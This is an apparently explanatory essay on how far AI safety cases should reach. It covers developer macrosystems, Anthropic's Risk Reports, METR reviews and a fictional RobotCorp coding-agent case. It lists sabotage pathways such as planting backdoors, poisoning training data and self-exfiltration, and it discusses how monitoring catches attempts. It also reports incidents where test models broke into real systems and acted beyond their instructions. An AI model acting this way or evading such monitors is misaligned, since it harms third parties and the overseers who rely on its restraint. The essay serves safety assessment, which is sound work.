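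The number of combinations to consider grows quickly with the number of models. An agent and a watchdog, each either reliable or unreliable, have four possible combinations, and ten models have 1,024. A million subsystems form about 500 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

Clymer and colleagues propose indirect evidence instead. The developer could monitor communication between AI systems and estimate how many illicit messages could pass unnoticed. It could also measure how the quality of the systems' work on a dangerous problem changes as the number of systems rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. It could then look for causes that might make many systems misbehave together, and argue that each is unlikely.

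This evidence would be useful, but it is much weaker than the evidence for a single subsystem. A trend measured in groups of up to 1,000 instances may not continue up to a million. Large groups might also hide what they can do, although Clymer and colleagues think sampling individual outputs would reveal extreme cases. One of their arguments against a jailbreak spreading between instances is that different AI systems have different weaknesses. A million instances with identical weights probably share the same weaknesses, so a developer might have to run several differently trained models for the argument to hold.

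Drawing the macrosystem's boundary around one developer is also a problem because interactions often cross it. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found in mid-2026 that these companies rarely connected agents on purpose, apart from using coding tools that create worker agents for parts of a task. More often, agents working for different employees might interact by accident through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Two such agents could easily come from rival developers. Most of the million instances in one developer's macrosystem, however, may never affect one another.

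Reid and colleagues instead group deployments by who governs the agents. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop the whole system. "Federated governance" covers agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and "open environments" have no central authority. A macrosystem most resembles singular governance, but a developer whose customers build their own agents does not have that much control. Even with an excellent safety case for its macrosystem, a developer could be unable to prevent a failure caused by interactions across organisations.

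The case for treating everything a developer deploys as one system is stronger for shared flaws than for interactions between instances. A flaw in the weights affects every instance at once, even if the instances never interact, and only the developer can retrain the model. Most interactions involve a smaller group of instances that someone, often the customer, could test together.

### What later work has kept

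The framework has been influential, but the word "macrosystem" does not seem to have caught on. Feakins and colleagues report that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built their sketches and templates on the framework's categories of argument, and that the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus*, an international research agenda, both used it to help define safety cases. None of these uses required treating the whole macrosystem as the system being assured.

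Seven months later, Buhl and colleagues wrote more generally of "a system" in "a given operational context". A developer could still use those terms to cover everything it deploys, but it doesn't have to. The wording is easier to apply, but it also makes it easier for a developer to leave out something it deploys.

Clymer himself later narrowed the scope, and his 2025 example with colleagues covers only one AI assistant and its safeguards. It sets a one-month limit for correcting the deployment, a milder response policy than taking everything offline. The smaller scope lets the example use red-team results to estimate the risk numerically, which would be very difficult for a whole macrosystem.

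Barrett and colleagues use the term "system-in-context" for a description of a system and its operating environment. They also want a record of how the system could change over the period the claim covers, which adds detail to the deployment window. In their robotics example, the general-purpose model comes from a supplier and counts as part of the environment, so the robotics company's safety case relies on the model but does not assure it. Clymer and colleagues would put the same model inside the supplier's macrosystem, and the robotics company in that macrosystem's deployment setting.

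Researchers also remain concerned about interactions. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, from December 2025, argues that compliance by each component does not guarantee control of the network, and that safety is a property of how models interact. Company policies have been slower to address this. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case noted that the company had identified risks from many agents interacting, but its safety framework did not cover them. No developer appears to have published a safety case for its whole macrosystem, although Anthropic's company-wide Risk Reports have a similarly broad scope.

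## Claims about a developer's activities as a whole

A macrosystem contains everything a developer deploys. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover more because they assess what the company does, including how it trains, tests and uses models it never sells. Anthropic started with arguments about a single hypothetical model and gradually expanded to this scope.

### From one model to several

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Anthropic explored how it might one day argue that a much more capable model would not commit sabotage. (ASL, or AI Safety Level, is Anthropic's name for its tiers of protection.) The first sketch relied on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, so it covered the model itself. The second relied on control, so it covered the model together with its monitors and restrictions. The third was based on what training had rewarded, so it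 was largely a claim about the process that produced the model.

A year later, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice report for Anthropic on all the models it had deployed as of that summer. They concluded that the risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and agreed. The evidence came mostly from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had studied especially closely. The report listed conditions under which the conclusion would extend to later models.

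Anthropic's policy at the time required a full case about misalignment only once a model could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but found the possibility increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, so it wrote a case anyway. The *Sabotage Risk Report* is about Opus 4.6 and covers only harm caused largely by the model's own actions. It does not cover harm from, for example, a criminal asking the model for help with a weapon.

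### The sabotage argument

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The argument has four main claims:

1. Models trained under Anthropic's current practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
2. Anthropic looked for such goals in Opus 4.6 and found no evidence of them.
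3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this search.
4. Opus 4.6 is limited in its ability to reason without leaving a trace and to carry out long, complex plans, so it would struggle to do anything ambitious and harmful under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

The third claim supports the second, because a search that finds nothing is poor evidence if the model could have hidden what the searchers were looking for.

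The first claim is about the company, even though the report is about one model. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic had widely deployed the previous model, Opus 4.5, without seeing warning signs, and had trained Opus 4.6 in a similar way. Anthropic says this reasoning cannot show that all its future models will be safe, because it requires a predecessor nearly as capable as the new model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave the argument less weight because the jump in capability was larger than before.

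Anthropic also checked whether training might reward a model for seeking power. It had Opus 4.5 read the code for each reinforcement learning environment and score it from 0 (no concern) to 100. The grader failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. The check is useful for finding obvious mistakes, but it is not very independent because the grader was an earlier model from the same company.

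Anthropic considers its case weaker for a model that has a dangerous goal only in certain situations. Its tests might not include those situations, so it relies more on monitoring the model's actions. The likelihood of sabotage also depends on what models can do and how people use them. Anthropic would consider sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and worked only where people were heavily involved in reviewing the results. It would consider sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. The company could therefore raise the risk by supervising the same model less.

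The report then applies the argument to eight pathways to harm:

1. doing deliberately poor work across a wide range of safety research;
2. sabotaging particular pieces of safety research;
3. planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models;
4. poisoning the training data of future models;
5. copying itself out of the company and operating on its own;
6. running a hidden, lasting copy of itself inside the company;
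7. sabotaging research at other well-resourced AI developers;
8. sabotaging decisions in major governments.

### The company as the assured object

Later in February, Anthropic rewrote its policy and published its first Risk Report, which it describes as "not scoped to a single AI model". Anthropic says the report assesses the company's activities as a whole and considers all its models, including those it runs only internally. The sabotage argument became one of four parts:

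| Risk | Models examined most closely | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The claim covers the whole company, but most of the detailed evidence is about Opus 4.6. Anthropic treats its other models more briefly because it considers the most capable and most heavily used model the main concern. This reasoning works for sabotage inside the company. For known weapons, however, the most capable model also has the strongest protections, so Anthropic also looked at Sonnet 4, the most capable of the models with weaker protections, which a case about Opus 4.6 alone would have had no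 reason to include.

The report also concludes that Anthropic's development and deployment of AI pass a societal cost-benefit test, because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. Most safety cases argue that a system is safe enough in use, whereas this is an argument that the company should carry on with its work, so a reader could accept all four risk ratings and still reject it.

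### What a Risk Report must include

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each of these reports to cover every model that is publicly deployed when the report comes out. The report must also cover any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does fully autonomous research on a large scale. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months rather than with each release, and publishes shorter analyses of individual models in between.

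Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times by July, and version 3.4 was still current in mid-November. Most of the changes concern thresholds and reviews, but the wording on scope changed too. Under version 3.4, a report covers the company's "models and actions" as of a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. This allows time to check the report, but it also means the report can miss new models. The August 2026 report had a cut-off of 15 July and did not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after that date.

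Version 3.4 also narrows the test for internal models. Anthropic now has to include an internal model only if its risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in a *previous Risk Report*, whereas version 3.0 compared it with the public models. Read literally, the new test would let Anthropic cover a powerful internal model in one report and leave it out of the next, even if no public model comes close to it. The rule about large-scale autonomous research would still apply, and Anthropic can include more than the policy requires.

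### Marginal risk and everyone's risk

Anthropic assesses two kinds of risk for each danger. The marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Suppose five developers offer equally capable and well-protected models, and together they create a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. If one shut down, most attackers would switch to the other four, and the chance might fall only to 0.9%. Each developer could then truthfully call its marginal risk small, at 0.1 percentage points, even though the absolute risk is 1%.

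Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. The new policy does make the marginal argument harder to use. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is low, it must compare itself with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and say what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report.

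The absolute and marginal figures apply to different systems. The absolute figure describes a hypothetical industry in which every developer is identical to Anthropic, so the company can calculate it from its own evidence. To estimate the marginal figure, Anthropic needs to know how dangerous its rivals' models are and how well those rivals protect them.

### Harm inside other organisations

Pathways 7 and 8 take place at other AI developers and in governments. Anthropic expected both groups to use Opus 4.6 substantially, but said it knew less about the details of their use than about its own.

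Some of its evidence still applies there. If Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals, it has none in a government office either. The first three claims, about training practices and the search for hidden goals, carry over fairly well, provided the model behaves in those offices as it did in the tests. The fourth claim carries over badly because it relies on Anthropic's own monitoring and security. Most of the monitoring Anthropic lists, such as automated checks on its staff's coding sessions and proposed code changes, covers work inside the company. For outside customers, the list includes a way to report problems.

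A government may also use a different model. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic separately assessed the alignment of Claude Gov, its version of Claude for government customers, and of a variant of Opus 4.6 that refuses less. Claude Gov was based on the older Sonnet 4.5, so tests of the standard Opus 4.6 would not have been enough to assess it.

In April, Anthropic left out both outside pathways for Mythos Preview because the model was not on general release. A limited release reduces the number of places where harm could happen. But these pathways are about powerful organisations, which are likely candidates for early access to a restricted model, so who the customers were matters more here than how many there were.

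Anthropic restored the outside pathways in August, after it had released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, to the public. It claimed that catastrophic harm from outside use was less likely than harm from internal use, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", because outside organisations probably use the models less than it does and more cautiously. Both reasons are guesses about how other organisations work. Anthropic therefore has reasonable evidence that its models are unlikely to attempt this kind of sabotage, but little evidence that anyone would stop an attempt.

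### The August report and Model 2

The August 2026 report concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. A "Model 1" also appears but is broadly similar to the Mythos models. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic describing Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

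Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 would therefore not appear in a safety case for the company's products. Yet six of the eight pathways involve work inside Anthropic, and Model 2 is best suited to that work.

The August argument is more formal than the February one. It divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that shows up across a wide range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow ones ("context-dependent"). For each kind $i$, Anthropic multiplies three factors, and the total is

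$$R=\sum_i P_i\,H_i\,U_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that this kind of misalignment is present, $H_i$ is the expected harm if it is, and $U_i$ is the share of that harm that the company's safeguards would not prevent.

Anthropic has observed some misalignment, so the argument about this known kind depends on the harm being small and the safeguards working. The argument about unknown pervasive misalignment depends mainly on its being improbable. Anthropic calls it very unlikely, but says its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He argues that if pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, the company's picture of its models is already badly wrong, and it is unlikely to have prepared for the consequences. He accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

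Much of the case depends on the claim that the models are poor at hiding their reasoning and actions. Without that claim, the absence of warning signs would be much weaker evidence, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail.

The overall rating has changed as follows:

| Report | Main models | Risk from sabotage or misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (practice) | Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
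| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Axios says that Anthropic raised the rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz's account of the report adds that its formal argument still came out at "very low" for the risks it covers, and that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a saboteur poisoning the training data, as "low", so on his reading the total could not have been any lower. (The separate rise in its February estimate for biological weapons came from the missing classifiers on its contractor platforms.)

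### Test agents on the live internet

Testing a model with its cyber safeguards off is safe only if the test environment is sealed or the model keeps to its targets, and in the summer of 2026 both conditions failed.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems without permission. The models had internet access because an outside company had misconfigured its test environment. Mowshowitz reports that 141,006 test runs had this unintended access, and that Anthropic found the incidents only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. That is about one break-in per 47,000 runs. In most runs the model may have had no reason to go beyond its assigned targets, so the rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has a reason. The incidents do show that a rare behaviour can lead to a real break-in when a developer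 runs tests on this scale.

Five days later, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so containment had not failed. The mistake was expecting the model to stay within its instructions.

In the framework by Clymer and colleagues, a sealed test environment would be a deployment assumption. The incidents show how much a model's behaviour matters once such an assumption fails. Anthropic's later assessment describes a transcript in which the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Its actions were consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the truth more obvious, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic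 judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, since the models only tried to solve their exercises.

The models broke into strangers' computers while doing their assigned task, and none of the eight pathways describes this kind of harm. The models weren't trying to escape, help a successor or corrupt anyone's research. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's claim that its list of threats is sufficient. He argues that showing eight chosen dangers are under control is good evidence about other dangers only if the company did not design its defences around those eight.

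The incidents also bear on Anthropic's argument that it would catch a misaligned model. For most internal threats, it reasons that a model would need several attempts, that some would happen where the company is monitoring, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. Suppose monitoring covers 30% of attempts and catches half of those, so that each attempt has a 15% chance of detection. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is

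$$1-0.85^{10}\approx 80\%$$

The figure for a single attempt is only 15%, so the argument is much stronger for slow sabotage than for an attack that works the first time. In the misconfigured tests, the models broke into real systems three times before anyone noticed. These incidents don't directly test the argument, because the environment belonged to another company and may not have had Anthropic's usual monitoring. But the testing was part of Anthropic's activities, which the report is supposed to cover.

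The August rating does not reflect all of this evidence, because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's incident when it published the report.

### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers have examined parts of these reports in detail. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and its March revision, and saw text that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

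METR's most critical review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the risk could still have been very low. METR (2026) put analytical rigour first among the significant problems.

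Anthropic prepared changes to the section in response. METR reached the same verdict on the revised version, though it expected Anthropic to publish the changes. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR much more material, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

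That threshold has been hard to define. It is meant to mark the point when AI begins to speed up AI progress dramatically. In version 3.0 of the policy, it was the point at which a model could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic later explained that "progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain ($9 \times 9$). In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were making a dramatic difference but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons.

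Since the threshold now depends on the pace of progress, a company can cross it without any particular model doing so. This happened within days of METR's review. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that Anthropic wrote in its system card of 9 November that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner says both statements can be true because the first is about a model and the second is about the company.

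The difference could affect whether a Risk Report needs external review. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed it but no model has, it is unclear from the wording whether the requirement applies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review anyway, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report.

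METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws the boundary differently. It assesses the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. It covers more companies than a Risk Report but only one kind of danger, an agent operating outside its developer's control.

### Did the wider scope cost rigour?

The wider scope does not seem to have caused the problems METR found in the February report. The section METR criticised focuses on one model, Opus 4.6, and its conclusion depends on a judgement that the model was far from able to automate research fully. Anthropic admitted that its tests for this were saturating, meaning models were scoring too close to the top for the results to be informative.

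The report's wide scope may have indirectly contributed to its weaknesses by leaving less effort for each part. The sabotage section runs to about 45 pages and closely follows the separate report on Opus 4.6. The section on automated research has about five pages, and the last of these also contains the overall assessment, future plans and discussion of other models. But a narrow scope doesn't guarantee care either. In its April update, which covered only Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

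The clearer errors in the company-wide reports have been omissions. Anthropic overlooked its contractor platforms in February, and nobody noticed that thousands of supposedly sealed tests were connected to the internet. Because the company's claim covered all its activities, both omissions were errors that it had to correct. A claim about only its public products could have stayed true throughout, although the danger would have been the same.

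The reports also cover less than "activities as a whole" suggests. Cyberattacks by users are not among the main threats, which Mowshowitz finds odd. In February, Anthropic's description of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but from April it excluded "honest mistakes". The misalignment case would therefore not cover a coding agent that accidentally brought down a hospital's computers.

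The clearest drawback of the wider scope is that outsiders have trouble checking the evidence. Anyone with an account can try to get past the classifiers on a public model, but a reviewer judging how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research needs to see that research, which is among the company's most valuable secrets. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

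## Claims about an application built on someone else's model

Anthropic knows much less about how its customers use Claude than about how its own staff do. Traditional safety engineers would start with the customers, because they assess a machine where people will use it. They would want a safety case for each application of a model, even if the model's developer had already written its own.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the safety of a particular application "downstream" safety. AI developers mostly work "upstream", studying what a model can do in general. The paper's example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use and concentrate on the integrity of its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff,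 and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. A safety case written for one of these uses would not be adequate for the other.

McDermid and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the capability thresholds Google DeepMind was using at the time. A model that can acquire computing resources and run more copies of itself could contribute to many kinds of harm, but it could also use those resources for pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer. On the downstream view, nobody can assess the risk or the benefit without knowing the application.

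This argument is persuasive for harm that happens within the application, but much less so for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected route to the model, and even an excellent safety case for a factory robot doesn't make the other routes safer. McDermid and colleagues accept that upstream work covers a wider range of harms, and they want to connect the two approaches. For example, what a developer learns about a model's limitations could help an engineer fine-tune it to plan voyages for autonomous ships.

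### The model as one part of a system

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, 2025) describes how a safety case for a whole system can include a general-purpose model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and equity. An integrated one connects the technical, social and ethical parts so that readers can trace how they fit together. A grounded one follows long-established safety practice by attending to context and keeping effort proportionate to the risk.

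The approach is meant for both narrow AI and systems built on frontier models. Habli and colleagues give particular attention to new hazards from a frontier model's advanced abilities, but address them within a wider safety case for the system.

This changes which facts about a model matter most. Suppose tests show that a model sometimes deceives its users and sometimes gets arithmetic wrong. The model's developer would probably worry more about the deception, but a hospital that uses the model to calculate drug doses might have to worry more about the arithmetic, unless a separate program checks every dose.

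The balance Habli and colleagues want also makes a safety case harder to judge. Closer monitoring might make an application safer but require staff to read private conversations, and no test can determine how much privacy the added safety is worth.

### Hazards before arguments

Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which criticises AI researchers for concentrating on the moment of deployment. Its more basic objection is that safety cases for frontier AI often skip much of the risk assessment from which a safety argument is normally built. In that assessment, engineers describe the system and its context, list the events that could cause harm, reduce the risk of each, and record the remaining risk for a named person to accept or reject. Feakins and colleagues also find that frontier AI safety cases define harm inconsistently. They ask whether giving a system the wrong goal is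 a hazard only when the damage could reach billions of dollars.

They also criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues for resting its claim about novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. They disagree with a suggestion they find in the AI Security Institute's work that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems, because they think a more capable and opaque system may need a safer organisation around it.

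In their case study, the top goal is instead that a "Frontier AI System" does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: the system having capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to conceal different goals. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

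The paper works through the weapons risk briefly:

1. The model learns about weapons from its training data, and the developer cannot remove all the relevant material at that scale.
2. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, which works imperfectly.
3. It adds further training, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers.
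4. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

From this, a reader can see why the developer added each measure and what it left undone, which they could not learn from a single test score after training. The case study addresses the safety engineers' complaint that development is neglected, but it names no application, so it does not address their other point, that safety depends on use. Leaving out use is reasonable for weapons, since the developer is best placed to reduce that risk for every product at once. But the case study would not help a company decide whether to put the model in its own product.

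### A robot maker and its coding agent

Barrett and colleagues tried to make that kind of decision for a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people, for example in car factories and biology laboratories. The chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to develop the robots' software faster and more cheaply. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code written by people, so its safety team has to address only what the agent adds.

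The team eventually drew the boundary like this:

| Part of the assured system | Relied on but not assured |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 as RobotCorp configures it, with its scaffold and permissions | Gemini 2.5 as Google supplies it |
| Checks on the code the agent writes | The internet and the wider network |
| Features of the robots that prevent harm if bad code gets through | RobotCorp's corporate functions |
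| Monitoring for attacks by the agent on other company systems | Laws, regulators and the person making the decision |

Gemini 2.5 appears on both sides because RobotCorp assures only a particular configuration of model version, scaffold and permissions. RobotCorp can test how that configuration behaves on its own code, but it cannot examine how Google trained the model.

If any of the three parts changes, the agent loses permission to merge code into RobotCorp's products until the company retests it, though it can still propose changes. This is a good answer to the problem Lee and colleagues raised about third parties updating their models, as long as RobotCorp finds out about the update. If a supplier altered a model without changing its version number, the agent would keep its permission to merge.

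### From deployment to further investment

RobotCorp's first, much broader plan was to make Gemini 2.5 available for general use throughout the company. The team hoped to use Google DeepMind's published safety case on scheming as part of its own, but found three problems with this.

The published claim covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight. As Barrett and colleagues put it, a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The level of harm did not fit RobotCorp, which wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the $1 billion that *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had assumed. The case also had defeaters that RobotCorp could not remove, including some that Google DeepMind had acknowledged.

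The team next restricted the agent to the product development team, which would use it only to write product code. The safety team would not use it, because an agent that helped build RobotCorp's safety systems might weaken them. The agent would also have no access to the safety case or to the decision about its own deployment. This separation is hard to maintain completely. For instance, if the agent writes tests for its own code, those tests become part of the evidence that the code is safe. And for now only company policy keeps the agent out of the safety case, so staff could break the rule without anyone noticing.

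The team then widened the system to include the software development process and the robots' environment. Bad code can injure a worker only if it gets through RobotCorp's checks and the robot's physical protections also fail. Those protections would include limits on the robot's output that no software can override and safety monitors that do not depend on the agent's code.

The proposed checks on the code are also more demanding than ordinary review:

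- Every change must correspond to an approved requirement or change ticket.
- Several automated tools examine it, chosen so that they do not all miss the same things.
- Another tool looks at the agent's whole history, in case it has spread an attack over several harmless-looking changes.
- Two people review anything relevant to safety. The engineer who prompted the agent cannot be the reviewer, and reviewers first read the code without the agent's explanation.
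- If RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws its recent code.

These checks replaced an untested assumption, inherited from Google DeepMind, that oversight good enough for human employees is good enough for an AI. RobotCorp would plant harmful changes and measure how many its checks prevent or detect, assuming an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. Four of the ten defeaters the team had collected for its oversight argument no longer applied, because all four were objections to the idea that a human reviewer could outwit the agent.

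RobotCorp still had almost no evidence that the new checks would work, so the team also changed the decision. The head of product development would decide only whether to pay for more safety controls and evidence, and the company would consider deployment at a later review.

A team that keeps changing the system until the safety case works is suspicious, and one of Barrett and colleagues' own warning questions is whether a case becomes coherent "only by narrowing the system boundary". The changes at RobotCorp seem legitimate because they would alter what happens in the company. Fewer people would use the agent, and workers would have new protections against its code. If the company had only declared other uses out of scope while staff carried on with them, the case would have looked better without making anyone safer.

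### One chance in 10,000

RobotCorp's top claim is that the probability of its agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The company counts harm over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code, which could be many years. (Read literally, the definition lets a robot injure one person, which is surprising for a company whose robots work beside people.)

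The team divided this probability between human malice, mistakes by the agent and scheming by the agent:

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000}+\frac{1}{40{,}000}+\frac{1}{40{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Barrett and colleagues worked out only the scheming part, and left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside the project. A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' code or by acting directly on the company's systems, for instance by diverting money to buy computing power. In the draft, the first route can use up the entire 1 in 40,000 allowance, which leaves nothing for the second. Barrett and colleagues say they have not yet set these allocations, and they list as an open defeater that the 1 in 10,000 figure has no derivation.

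Still, the numbers help to explain why it was useful to include the robots in the system. Suppose, as an illustration, that the agent tries once to plant harmful code, and that the physical protections fail in 1 out of 100 such cases. If the two layers fail independently, the code checks may miss at most a share $m$ of attempts, where

$$m \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{40{,}000}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{400}$$

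To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 400, RobotCorp would have to plant about 1,200 harmful changes and catch them all, which seems laborious but possible. Without the physical protections, the checks could miss at most 1 in 40,000 harmful changes, and the company would have to plant about 120,000.

The calculation relies on two assumptions that favor RobotCorp. The first is that the agent makes only one attempt. If it made ten, the required miss rate would be a tenth as high. The second is that the layers fail independently. They may not, because an agent that knows the robot's physical limits could write code that does harm within them.

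### A rehearsal with little evidence

The trial was a role-playing exercise that a team of four worked on over 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. Some played the experts who write the safety case, and others played the managers who rely on it. They mainly wanted to test a way of checking whether managers understand the arguments they approve, and they used the robots as a practice case. They designed tests of that understanding but did not run them.

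Almost all the evidence for the new controls is marked "to be gathered". The team did not assess its overall confidence in the case or compare the cost of the controls with the money the agent would save. Late in the project, it compared its work with British government guidance on disloyal employees and found that it had not considered that the agent might influence staff, teach a malicious employee new skills or help an outsider get into RobotCorp's systems.

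The trial is therefore weak evidence that a company could complete a safety case like this one. It is better evidence about what customers need from their suppliers, because the team ran into that problem as soon as it tried to use a real published case. Eleven of the 18 defeaters in the team's main list concern the inability argument it took from Google DeepMind. Barrett and colleagues expect to remove that argument from any future version.

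### What suppliers in other industries provide

Carmakers also use other companies' parts, and some suppliers develop a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The car industry's safety standard calls such a part a "Safety Element out of Context". According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, the part comes with a safety manual that sets out the constraints on its use and what the carmaker must do when integrating it. Software described as safe meets its safety requirements only under the conditions in the manual.

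Barrett and colleagues found that frontier AI developers do not currently supply anything equivalent. An inability case that assumed no oversight would work for a customer almost anywhere, but the researchers expect such cases to become impossible for the most capable models. A case that the model's goals are sound in every setting would work just as well, but they know of none. Customers therefore have to make a control argument based on their own protections, as RobotCorp tried to do. Barrett and colleagues call this a major structural problem for a technology with millions of downstream deployers. Each deployer would have to repeat much of the same difficult work, though the developer knows the model far better.

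Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case into pieces, such as a separate "pretraining safety case", because they worry that people will lose sight of how the pieces affect one another. But they also note that established safety cases can include analyses of components. A component case is compatible with their advice if the customer treats it as one input and still assesses the whole application.

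### Why developers might refuse

Developers have good reasons for not having written component cases, the most obvious being that they cannot foresee every application. The safety engineers' own experience supports this. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* draws on one author's work advising on an electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or might drive only the rear wheels. McDermid and colleagues report that analysing all the possible arrangements is more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

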